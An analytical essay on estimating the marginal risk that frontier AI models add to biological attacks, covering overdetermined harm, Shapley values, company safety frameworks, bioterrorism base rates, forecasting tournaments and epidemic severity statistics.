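The missing 0.3 points are harm that either model is enough to cause. Neither company can prevent it alone, so neither counts it. If the companies instead used a world without AI as the baseline, both would count this harm. Each would report 0.4 points, including the shared 0.3, and the reports would add up to 0.8.

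The mistake arises when each company assumes the other's model is available anyway, either because both are about to release or because both models are already out. Considering the models one at a time can still give the correct total, as when the first company to release reports 0.4 points and the second reports 0.1.

One way to divide the total without gaps or double counting is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. Each participant's share is the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over every order in which the participants could join. With two models, there are only two orders to average over.

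| Order of release | Added by model A | Added by model B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B, then A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Each model gets 0.25 points, or 2.5 expected deaths a year. That split seems fair for some purposes, such as dividing the cost of a shared compensation fund. It is the wrong number for a release decision, because no available choice changes the risk by 0.25 points. Withdrawing one model lowers the risk by 0.1 points, and withdrawing both lowers it by 0.5. A company that used 2.5 deaths in the balance check would overstate the benefit of withdrawing its model by a factor of 2.5.

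Blame does not clearly follow the Shapley value either. The companies get equal shares even if one released first and the other followed knowing exactly what it was adding to, or if one tried hard to prevent misuse and the other did not. The shares also shrink as more companies release models. If a third, interchangeable model arrived and the total stayed at 0.5 points, each share would fall to about 0.17, though the first two companies had done nothing to deserve less blame. The Shapley value is also hard to estimate in practice, because an assessor needs an estimate for every combination of models, and ten models have more than a thousand combinations.

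### Harm that no single company makes worse

Philosophers call harm overdetermined when more than one cause would have been enough to produce it. Such cases are a problem for the counterfactual comparative account of harm, which holds that an act harms someone if that person would have been better off had the act not happened. The account works well in ordinary cases. But suppose two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. He would have died even if one of them had not fired, so the account implies that neither shooter harmed him, which is hard to believe.

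Derek Parfit discusses this case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a chapter on "mistakes in moral mathematics". One mistake is to consider only the effects of single acts. Parfit argues that an act which harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. To avoid blaming bystanders, he counts only the acts of the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. For the shared 0.3 points, that group is the two companies. A defender of the counterfactual account can similarly apply the test to both releases together rather than to each in turn.

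Parfit also thinks it is a mistake to credit each person with a share of what a group achieves. In his example, four people are needed on a platform to save a hundred trapped miners. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten people on your own, in which case someone else will take your place on the platform. You should save the ten, because the miners will be saved either way, even though your share of the miners would be 25. A company that relied on its Shapley value to decide whether to release a system would make much the same mistake.

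Parfit's two points imply that what a company should do next depends on the difference it can make, but that it may also be responsible afterwards for harm it could not have prevented alone. Some legal systems make a similar distinction. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused his cancer. Each mine could argue that he would have become ill even without its asbestos, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold each of them liable.

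A threshold that doesn't account for overdetermination can fail to cover any model. In Meta's February 2025 framework, as Williams and colleagues quote it, a model reached the critical level only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two models could each enable the scenario, neither would meet that definition, however likely the catastrophe was.

A company can accept all of this and still object to being restricted, arguing that harm cannot justify a restriction that would not prevent it. This argument is sound for one restriction considered alone, and the suitability check already allows for it.

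The argument has less force for a regulator. The EU's AI Office or a legislature can set a rule for both companies, and a rule that covered both would prevent 0.5 points rather than 0.1. The right baseline for that decision includes only the models that the regulator cannot reach, such as open weights that people have already downloaded. A company's claim that its restraint would change nothing may also be false. For misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions that would have to hold:

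- Attackers know about the other model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing from using the two models together.

They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. For instance, an attacker might choose a famous model over a more capable but little-known one. In the example, each model could add its 0.1 points because any of these conditions fails.

### How small steps add up

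A baseline that includes every existing model changes whenever someone releases another. Suppose a regulator would refuse any package of models that added more than 10 expected deaths a year, but it assesses models one at a time and approves any that adds no more than one expected death a year to the current total. If twenty companies each applied to release a model that added exactly one, the regulator would approve them all. Together the models would add 20 expected deaths a year, twice the most it would have accepted if the companies had applied together.

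Each of those assessments could be accurate. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the same pattern, in which each model looks safe but the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares it to the story of the frog that does not notice the water heating up.

Moving baselines cause less trouble in other industries. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This rules out even small increases in danger. A new train also usually replaces an old one, whereas a new open model is added to those people have already downloaded.

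A fixed baseline shows how the deaths add up. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons uses one. It depends on whether a model can replace scarce experts whom a team would otherwise need, for example in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. With such a baseline, the regulator in the example would notice when the total reached 10 deaths a year, but would still have to decide what to do about the eleventh company, whose model is no worse than the first ten. Refusing it would prevent only one of the eleven deaths a year. It makes sense to report both numbers, using the total since a fixed date to judge whether the overall risk is acceptable and the marginal figure to judge what a particular restriction would achieve.

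### What companies promise when competitors do less

Several companies use a moving baseline in their safety policies. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* normally bars the company from deploying a model with a High capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. The April 2025 version added an exception that lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed and that the adjustment would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than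 the other developer's.

The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but still lets it lower its safeguards almost to that developer's level. If one company abandoned its safeguards, every company with a similar clause could reduce its own to almost nothing. The condition on overall risk should stop that, but OpenAI does not define "meaningfully", so in the two-model example an assessor could call one extra expected death a year negligible or unacceptable.

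Companies would also struggle to establish that the conditions hold. A developer can find it hard to assess even its own model. Williams and colleagues note that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Competitors keep some safeguards confidential, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to underestimate those safeguards. Williams and colleagues doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

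Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause when it appeared. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework in August 2026, so the clause may change.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy contained a similar exception. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, takes a different approach. It separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it makes some stricter commitments conditional on competitors:

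- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

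The first two commitments apply only to models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, so a dangerous biological capability would not trigger them. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its current protections regardless of what competitors do. Its policy on biology therefore leaves less room than OpenAI's to lower the standard in response to a competitor's carelessness.

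GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic made the change because the total risk depends on every developer. If Anthropic paused while less careful companies continued, it would lose its ability to do safety research and the world might be no safer. The old policy also gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. The first argument applies the earlier reply about useless restrictions to a whole company, and it has the same weakness. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a pause would achieve nothing, and the company benefits if they believe that.

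The policy partly guards against that. Anthropic must acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on a marginal-risk argument to proceed, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', and what it has done to encourage regulation. Where that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

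## Estimating how often attacks would happen without AI

In the opening example, reducing the baseline from two attempted attacks a year to one every fifty years cut AI's added deaths a hundredfold. A developer can't learn the true baseline by testing its model, so assessors must rely on the record of past attempts, the rates of other rare kinds of violence, and expert judgement.

### What the record contains

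The number of past attempts depends on what counts as one. Righetti uses a database that lists 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 succeeded. Biological agents account for 130 of the attempts and 26 of the successes. Individuals acting alone made 48 of those 130 attempts and succeeded in 10. In an older count, the analyst Seth Carus found only 14 cases of terrorist interest in biological weapons in the 20th century. The terrorists acquired an agent in eight of them.

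"Success" here only means obtaining a weapon. Very few of these cases, such as the 2001 anthrax letters, led to deaths. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to produce a biological weapon. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which Transformer says killed 14 people, was chemical. No terrorist has ever caused an epidemic, which is the event that worries people most.

The record of attempts is also incomplete. Police may stop a plot early without disclosing it, or the plotter may give up before anyone notices. Righetti points out that American state and local police have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes they have handled themselves. His best example is ricin, a poison that does not spread from person to person. The public record has about eight American ricin incidents this century, or roughly 0.3 a year, but some of the experts he interviewed felt strongly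 that the true number of people intending such an attack was above 10 a year, more than 30 times as many.

Those experts may be wrong, and outsiders can't check. But even if the undercount is that large for biological attacks in general, the baseline risk shouldn't be 30 times higher. A successful attack that killed many people would be hard to hide, so nearly all the missing attempts must be failures. For example, one success in ten known attempts suggests a 10% chance of success. If another 290 attempts went unrecorded and all failed, the chance is about 0.3%, and there has still been only one success.

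The missing attempts matter much more for estimating what AI adds. If AI raised every attempt's chance of success by one percentage point, it would add 0.1 successes to the ten attempts but 3 to the three hundred. If it doubled each attempt's chance instead, it would add one success in both cases. An assessor therefore needs to know how many people try and fail, and whether AI would help all of them or mostly those who were already close to succeeding.

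### Fifty years without a deliberate epidemic

The absence of deliberate epidemics does not by itself show that the risk is tiny. If the yearly chance of such an epidemic, p, stayed constant over an illustrative 50-year record, the probability of seeing none in that period would be (1 − p)^50.

A common way to set an upper limit on p is to find the annual rate at which 50 years without an epidemic attack would have had only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^50 = 0.05 gives about 6% a year. On this evidence alone, we could rule out an average of one epidemic attack every ten years, but not one every twenty.

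Much lower rates are almost impossible to tell apart. Righetti's central estimates for epidemics caused by lone attackers are 0.15% a year without AI and 1% a year with one hypothetical level of AI help. The probability of 50 years without such an epidemic is 93% at the lower rate and 61% at the higher one. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would, after those 50 years, consider the lower one only about 60% likely. It would take roughly 350 years without such an epidemic to bring the odds to 20 to 1 in its favor.

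A decade without an epidemic attack after a model's release would not prove that the release was safe. Even if AI had raised the rate of such attacks to 1% a year, a decade without one would still be 90% likely.

The assumption of a constant rate is also questionable. The cost and expertise needed for an attack have been falling for decades, so data from the 1970s are less informative about today's risk than data from last year. Counting only recent years would make the record more relevant but even shorter.

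### Borrowing rates from other kinds of violence

Forecasters often estimate the chance of an unprecedented event from a reference class, a set of similar events that have happened before. Righetti wants to know how many people in a million in a given year would put at least a month of serious effort into causing an epidemic. He requires a month because many more people might say in a survey that a pandemic would be a good thing, or even press a button to start one, than would work towards it for weeks.

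Righetti starts with past plots involving unconventional weapons and asks whether each plotter might have tried to cause an epidemic if that had been feasible. This gives about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year. He then looks at other violence. Six commercial pilots attempted murder-suicide by crashing their aircraft between 1970 and 2024, or about one per 3 million pilot-years. Mass shootings in the United States occurred at a rate of about one per 12 million adults a year. Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism is more than ten times rarer than either, partly because an attacker would have to stay committed for a month, while a suicidal pilot would not.

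Righetti's closest comparison is with plots to assassinate an American president, of which there have been 32 since the Second World War. The main text of his report gives the rate as about 0.1 per million people a year, which looks like a mistake. Thirty-two plots among an average of 175 million adults over nearly eighty years is one per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025 per million people a year, which is the figure in his appendix.

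Righetti also estimates the rate of attacks from people's beliefs. He first estimates how many American adults hold views that, in extreme form, might justify an epidemic, such as apocalyptic or misanthropic ones. He then estimates what share of them endorse violence, and uses data on jihadist terrorism, far-right killings and environmental civil disobedience to estimate how often people with other extreme beliefs act on those beliefs. The result is about one attempt by an American adult every ten years, or one a century if only science graduates could carry it out. Righetti treats this as a lower bound because it leaves out people who have no ideology. The estimate also depends on a series of guesses, including one based on the size of online forums, where some members are presumably not serious.

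His final rates differ by training. The table combines them with his estimates of how many people in each group could succeed today without advanced AI.

| Group | People able to succeed | Intent per million people a year (90% interval) | Expected attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 22,000 | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.0066 |
| People with a science, technology, engineering or maths bachelor's degree | 100,000 | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.003 |
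| Everyone else | 49,000 | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) | 0.0005 |

The last column adds up to about 0.01, or a 1% chance of an attempt each year. Righetti's 90% interval for that total is 0.1% to 8%. This estimate covers only attempts by people who already have the ability, whereas the basic formula counts everyone who tries. Putting the 1% into that formula and multiplying it by a novice's chance of success would count the same obstacles twice.

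Biology PhDs make up about one in eight of the people in the table but about two-thirds of the expected attempts, because Righetti assumes they are ten times as likely to try as other science graduates. He links intent to ability because specialists are more aware that such an attack is an option, and because people are more willing to start something they expect to finish. Someone who would probably not spend a year on a 1% chance of success might spend three months on a 20% chance. Investigators also suspected an anthrax researcher, Bruce Ivins, of sending the 2001 anthrax letters.

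The argument is plausible, but one suspected case can't establish a factor of ten. The argument also complicates the comparison with and without AI. If ability encourages intent, a system that makes people more capable will also make some of them more willing to attack, so an assessor can't use the same rate of intent for both scenarios. Righetti allows for this by doubling the rate for science graduates in his AI scenario.

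Intent can also change for reasons unrelated to ability. Most terrorists do not try to kill as many people as possible, and a weapon that spreads would threaten their own supporters. Lone attackers have fewer supporters to worry about, though, and some might be attracted by the novelty. Terrorism also comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s. However, COVID-19 does not seem to have made ISIS or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons.

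The rates are uncertain. In an appendix, Righetti reviews similar evidence and concludes that about one person in a billion would make a serious attempt in a given year. The table's rate for science graduates is one in 33 million, about thirty times higher, and the expected deaths attributed to them would differ by the same factor. He doubts that further research will narrow the range much, although governments may be able to do better because they can see classified cases.

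### The 2022 forecasting tournament

An assessor can also use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists or forecasters, instead of building a rate from parts. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, is one of the largest such exercises to cover biological risk. Of its 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting competitions, and another 14 were experts on biological risk. Participants made their own forecasts, then worked in teams and tried to persuade one another.

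Bridget Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports the median forecasts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks by non-state actors killing over 1,000 people, expected number by 2050 | 1 | 2 |
| Attacks by states killing over 1,000 people, expected number by 2050 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Attacks by non-state actors killing over 100,000 people, expected number by 2050 | 0.038 | 0 |
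| Attacks by states killing over 100,000 people, expected number by 2050 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 0.8% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogen causes human extinction, by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% |

The superforecasters' and experts' estimates differ by a factor of two for attacks by non-state actors that kill over 1,000 people, and by a factor of a hundred for extinction. Discussion did not narrow the gap on extinction. By the end, superforecasters had cut their estimate for engineered pathogens by a factor of ten, while the experts' estimate had risen slightly.

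Both groups expected the future to be worse than the past. The experts' forecast of two attacks by non-state actors in the 28 years to 2050 works out to one every 14 years. If that had been the rate all along, the probability of 50 years without such an attack would have been only about 3%. At the superforecasters' rate of one every 28 years, it would have been about 17%. The experts, at least, must have been predicting a change, and most teams did expect technology to put dangerous pathogens within reach of more people. But many participants doubted that anyone would choose a weapon so difficult to aim.

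The experts' answers are hard to reconcile. Their median forecast was that no deliberate attack would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, yet they saw a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, some 80 million people, by 2100. Both forecasts could be right if most of the danger comes after 2050 or from accidents. The median of zero also doesn't reflect the minority who forecast more. Williams suggests that forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular ways a disaster could happen, or that they were thinking of one the questions didn't cover.

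It isn't clear which group to believe. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve fairly soon, and nobody knows whether their skill carries over to 2050 or 2100. Eight of the 14 biorisk experts were graduate students, and only seven of the 14 completed the final survey, which supplied the figures for extinction and for the loss of 10% of humanity. The organisers also recruited partly among existential risk researchers, who may have entered the field because they were already worried.

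Elicitation is also affected by the problems with the historical record. The teams disagreed about whether to count only confirmed attacks, or also suspected attacks, failed attacks, and cases where someone would have used a biological weapon but could not get one. Most counted only events that would have met the question's definition. That gave a base rate of zero for nearly every kind of attack except state attacks killing over 1,000 people, where they could point to Japan's use of biological weapons against China in the Second World War.

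### Probabilities for people who adapt

Some critics think the whole approach is mistaken because it treats terrorism like a natural hazard, such as an earthquake. Their argument began with the first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which the US Department of Homeland Security completed in 2006. The assessment ranked 28 agents by risk. Dozens of experts supplied probabilities for the choices that terrorists might make, and the department's models combined these in an event tree, a branching diagram that leads from the decision to attack to the consequences.

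The department asked the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, to review the work. Its report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), listed mathematical and statistical mistakes, models far more detailed than the data could support, and a basic problem with how the assessment treated terrorists. Five members of the review committee explained in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) that terrorists look for weaknesses and choose whatever best serves their goals. They wanted analysts to work out an attacker's likely choices from his objectives instead of asking experts for probabilities. They also complained that the model was opaque and made it hard to compare ways of reducing the risk.

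One of their arguments is weaker than the rest. They say that before 9/11, experts using this method would have multiplied a small probability for the target by a small probability for the weapon and dismissed the danger. But the method also involves adding up the branches of the event tree, so a low probability on each branch doesn't mean the total is low. If there is a 1% chance of an attack and ten equally likely targets, each target has a 0.1% chance of being attacked, and the total is still 1%.

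The Department of Homeland Security (2008) wrote a technical reply to a draft of the review. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) published a fuller defence in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They use the basic formula for expected deaths, but replace the number of attempts with a probability of attack. They concede that this probability is the hardest part to estimate, and that experts find it easier to say which of two attacks is more likely than to assign a probability to either.

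They still argue for using numbers, because verbal estimates can hide disagreements that numbers would expose. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write it, meant a 65% chance, but the State Department had understood something much lower. When Kent asked his co-authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

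Ezell and colleagues propose accounting for attackers who adapt by estimating the probabilities for today's defences and revising them whenever the defences change. They see no fundamental difference between these probabilities and those for natural hazards, which also depend on what the analyst knows.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reject that last claim because attackers, unlike earthquakes, can respond to a risk assessment. (Gerald Brown had served on the review committee.) Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who sees the list avoids the top two, because the authorities will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail. He picks the third, so the attacks the experts called most likely never happen. Another attacker, unsure what would work, might pick whichever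 attack the experts rated most likely to succeed, which would make any list seem right.

Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can still do his own research. In another of their examples, he can attempt attack A, which both sides think has a 30% chance of success, or attack B, which has a 60% chance. Either attack, if it succeeded, would kill a million people if nobody had prepared for it. The defender can concentrate on one attack and reduce its toll to 100,000, or spread the effort and reduce the toll of either to 200,000. A defender using a conventional analysis would expect B and defend only against B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, there is a 60% chance that he goes ahead with it and a 40% chance that he switches to A. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while spreading the effort saves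 576,000.

Past success rates can mislead in a similar way. Brown and Cox imagine records in which 46% of type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B. Skilled attackers had nearly all chosen A, and most unskilled ones had chosen B, but within each group B succeeded about twice as often as A. A defender who relied on the overall rates would strengthen the defences against A, which would push attackers towards B and make matters worse. Righetti partly guards against this error by using separate rates for people with different training.

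Ezell objected in a letter that toy examples do not show that the critics' own methods would work on real terrorism, and that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that one counterexample refutes a general claim, and that analysts can't allow for knowledge they don't have. They also criticised the 80% accuracy target of a military forecasting system that Ezell had cited. Its evaluators had found that a naive model could nearly reach that target, largely by predicting that current conditions would continue, while missing the start and end of every conflict. A yearly forecast of "no epidemic attack this year" would likewise have been right in each of the 50 quiet years, but would not have helped anyone prepare for a first attack.

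Brown and Cox show convincingly that a defender should not simply guard against whatever the experts rank highest. Their examples are a weaker objection to estimating how many attacks to expect worldwide, since an attacker who switches from one city to another leaves that total unchanged. The total changes when people adapt by deciding whether to attempt a biological attack at all. Righetti suggests that heavy media coverage of a dangerous virus might inspire several attempts at once, and a developer's announcement that its model is dangerously good at biology could conceivably do the same.

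Ezell and colleagues accept that nobody can be sure whether terrorists have noticed a new defence or changed their plans because of it, so they suggest giving decision-makers both the original estimate and the revised one. A developer considering vetted access could likewise report how many attempts it expects if would-be attackers carry on as before, and how many if some give up or switch to another model.

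## Estimating deaths from an attack that has never happened

The formula's third factor is the number of deaths when an attack succeeds. Since there has never been an epidemic attack, assessors have to take this number from events that seem similar, calculate it with a model, or ask experts.

The choice of method depends partly on whether the disease spreads from person to person. If it doesn't, deaths can't exceed the number of people the attack directly exposes. If it does, the people exposed directly may be a tiny share of the eventual victims, and the only firm limit is the world's population.

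| Method | Main inputs | Output | Testability | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past incidents and accidents | Recorded deaths and circumstances | A range of tolls that have occurred | Poor, because new incidents are rare | Treating the worst event so far as the worst possible |
| Severity distributions from natural epidemics | Deaths, duration and world population for past epidemics | A probability for each size of epidemic | Good for small epidemics, very poor for the largest | Misjudging the tail; confusing deaths per year with deaths per epidemic |
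| Exposure-and-response models (non-contagious agents) | People exposed, chance of illness, speed and effect of treatment | Deaths from one event | Partial, using accidents and medical records | Choosing a pessimistic value for every input |
| Transmission models (contagious agents) | Rate of spread, share of patients who die, timing of the response | The course of an epidemic over time | Partial, using natural outbreaks | Small errors that compound; assuming that people don't change their behaviour |
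| Exercises and expert judgement | A scenario, or specialists' knowledge | Weaknesses in the response, or a range of tolls | Very poor | Reading a scenario as a forecast; anchoring on earlier estimates |

### What past incidents can show

Past incidents are the most concrete evidence, but they are few and mostly small. Accidents add a few more cases. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not acknowledge the military's role until 1992, so even a deadly accident can be misattributed for years. Righetti also mentions the 1977 influenza pandemic, which some researchers attribute to a failed vaccine trial or a laboratory accident, although the cause remains disputed.

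An average of these incidents would be a poor estimate of deaths per attack. It would give no weight to an epidemic attack, because the record contains none. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls inferring future risks only from past ones the "Lucretius problem". Incident data cover only the first of the three groups of catastrophes it distinguishes: those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined.

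Incidents are more useful for checking parts of a model, such as how long doctors take to recognise an unusual disease and how many treated patients survive.

### Models of exposure, spread and response

An exposure-and-response model estimates deaths from a non-contagious agent by multiplying the number of people exposed by the chance that an exposed person falls ill, and then by the chance that a patient dies. Detection and medical care can reduce both chances.

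Suppose, with invented numbers, that an event exposes 1,000 people, that 40% of them would fall ill without treatment, and that half of those who fell ill would die. Without treatment, the toll is 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 200 deaths. If doctors recognise the disease early and get a fully effective preventive treatment to three-quarters of the people exposed, the toll falls to 50. If they reach only a quarter in time, it is 150. The same attack can therefore kill three times as many people depending on the medical response, so an assessor has to know about laboratories, medicine stocks and clinics as well as attackers.

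Assessors can check the medical half of such a model fairly well. Hospitals have records of how patients respond to treatment, and health departments can run drills to see how fast they distribute medicines. The exposure half is much harder to check, because only accidental releases test it under real conditions.

A transmission model usually divides the population into groups, such as people who could catch the disease, people who have it, and people who have recovered or died. At each step, the model moves some people from one group to the next. The most important input is the reproduction number, the average number of people whom each patient infects. The outbreak grows if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

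Small errors in the reproduction number compound. If each patient infects 1.5 others, one case leads to about 58 new cases in the tenth round of infection, compared with 1,024 if each patient infects two. An assessor who overestimated the reproduction number by a third would overestimate that round almost eighteenfold. Delays compound in the same way. If cases double every week, a health service that reacts a week later has twice as many patients when it starts.

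The reproduction number also falls when people stay at home, doctors isolate patients or governments distribute vaccines. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) cites modelling suggesting that Covid-19 would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries if nothing had slowed it. An assessor who assumes that people would carry on as normal during an attack could overestimate the deaths by a similar factor.

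The speed of vaccination can also change between one estimate and the next. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, describe a programme that would build enough capacity in advance to vaccinate 70% of the world's population within six months. They calculate that this would take less than half as long as it would if investment began only once a pandemic had started. If governments built that capacity, the death toll estimated with a transmission model should fall, even if the attacker and the AI system stayed the same.

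Natural outbreaks can partly validate these models, but a good fit to an outbreak that has already ended is weak evidence because the modeller can adjust the inputs until the curve matches. A better test is to compare a prediction made early in an outbreak with what happens, which mostly checks whether the modeller guessed people's behaviour correctly.

### Four centuries of natural epidemics

An assessor using a transmission model must specify a particular disease and response. An assessor who wants the average toll over many possible attacks can instead start from the range of natural epidemics. Marani and colleagues assembled records of 476 epidemics since 1600. They fitted their main curve only to the 395 that occurred up to 1945, because they wanted to describe epidemics that medicine had done little to stop. They excluded epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, and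 continuing ones such as HIV/AIDS.

Marani and colleagues had death tolls for 182 of the 395 epidemics. Another 108 had killed fewer than 10,000 people. For the remaining 105, they knew only the dates and durations, and they inferred from historical sources that the tolls were small.

They then calculated each epidemic's intensity, which is its deaths per year divided by the world's population at the time. They attribute 32 million deaths to the influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920, which gives it an intensity of 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year.

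Epidemic intensities above a minimum that corresponds to about 8,000 deaths a year today closely follow a generalised Pareto distribution. Its tail is heavy, meaning that rare, very large events contribute much of the average. For severe epidemics, the probability of exceeding an intensity *x* is roughly proportional to *x*^−0.71. Since 10^0.71 is about 5, an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare.

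The average therefore depends heavily on the largest events. Epidemics ten times as intense are only a fifth as common, so each tenfold step up the curve adds about twice as much to the average as the step before. If the curve went on forever, the average would be infinite, as it is for any Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 or less. An epidemic can't kill more people than exist, so the curve must stop somewhere. The average depends on where it stops, and there are almost no data at that end.

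Marani and colleagues tested the curve by randomly changing every recorded intensity by up to 50% in either direction, and the curve still fit. That is reassuring for small and medium epidemics, but less reassuring for the biggest, the 1918 pandemic. Estimates of its death toll run from 20 million to 100 million, and the upper figure is more than three times the one they used.

Glennerster and colleagues needed a finite average to work out how much to spend on vaccine capacity. They kept the shape of the curve but capped it at 17.8 deaths per thousand people per year, the intensity of the 1918 pandemic if it killed 100 million people. They call this cap conservative, acknowledge that small changes in the tail can greatly affect the average, and repeat their calculations with the cap halved, doubled and removed.

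Both teams also estimate how often epidemics occur, using the most recent 20 years of data. Marani and colleagues originally estimated that an epidemic as intense as Covid-19 would occur about once every 59 years. The journal later published *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), and Glennerster and colleagues use the corrected version to estimate one every 105 years. Neither figure is relevant to assessing an attack, because both describe how often epidemics start naturally. Only the severity curve is relevant to how many people die once an epidemic has begun.

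This kind of statistics is much easier to check where deaths are frequent. For instance, *Applications of Extreme Value Theory in Public Health* fits a related curve to weekly American deaths from pneumonia and influenza between 1979 and 2011.

According to *Applications of Extreme Value Theory in Public Health*, the rate in any year has about a 3% chance of exceeding the highest rate in that period, which would happen roughly once in 30 years. Researchers could find out within a career whether that estimate is badly wrong, but nobody can check an estimate for an epidemic that kills 100 million people in that time.

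### Converting deaths per year into deaths per epidemic

Righetti reports an average of about 2.2 million deaths for each year that an epidemic is under way, based on the curve of Marani and colleagues, and 1.5 million based on the adjusted version. The basic formula needs deaths per attack, so an assessor who enters 2.2 million for a two-year epidemic counts only half the deaths. Righetti assumes that an epidemic lasts two years, which gives 4.4 million and 3 million deaths. Durations of one to three years would give 2.2 to 6.6 million for the first curve.

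Covid-19 shows how large the gap can be. Marani and colleagues counted about 3.5 million deaths in 72 weeks, or 2.5 million a year. Righetti puts the full toll at about 20 million over three years, eight times the yearly figure. The longer period explains a factor of three. Much of the rest arises because Marani and colleagues used recorded deaths, while Righetti used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal period. Estimates of excess deaths are also uncertain, and Glennerster and colleagues cite one of 7 to 13 million.

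Multiplying by an average duration is also only an approximation. Suppose half of all epidemics kill 1 million people a year for one year, and the other half kill 3 million a year for three years. The average toll is 5 million, but multiplying the average intensity of 2 million deaths a year by the average duration of two years gives only 4 million. The result is too low because the epidemics that kill more people per year also last longer.

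Intensity also has to be scaled to today's population. An epidemic as intense as the one in 1918 would kill about 137 million of today's eight billion people over three years, more than four times the 32 million in the historical record.

### How the largest epidemics determine the average

After putting the main sources on a common scale, Righetti finds that most imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. When he excludes events that kill more than 100 million people, the range falls to 0.4 million to 1.1 million. Both ranges omit an analysis of twentieth-century influenza pandemics by Fan and colleagues, which implies about 20 million deaths. That figure is higher partly because it covers only pandemics, whereas the other sources include many smaller epidemics.

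A simplified example shows why the exclusion matters so much. Suppose every epidemic kills at least 10,000 people, and tolls follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 0.5. Before any cap, the probability that an epidemic kills more than *x* people is

**P(deaths > x) = (10,000 / x)^0.5**

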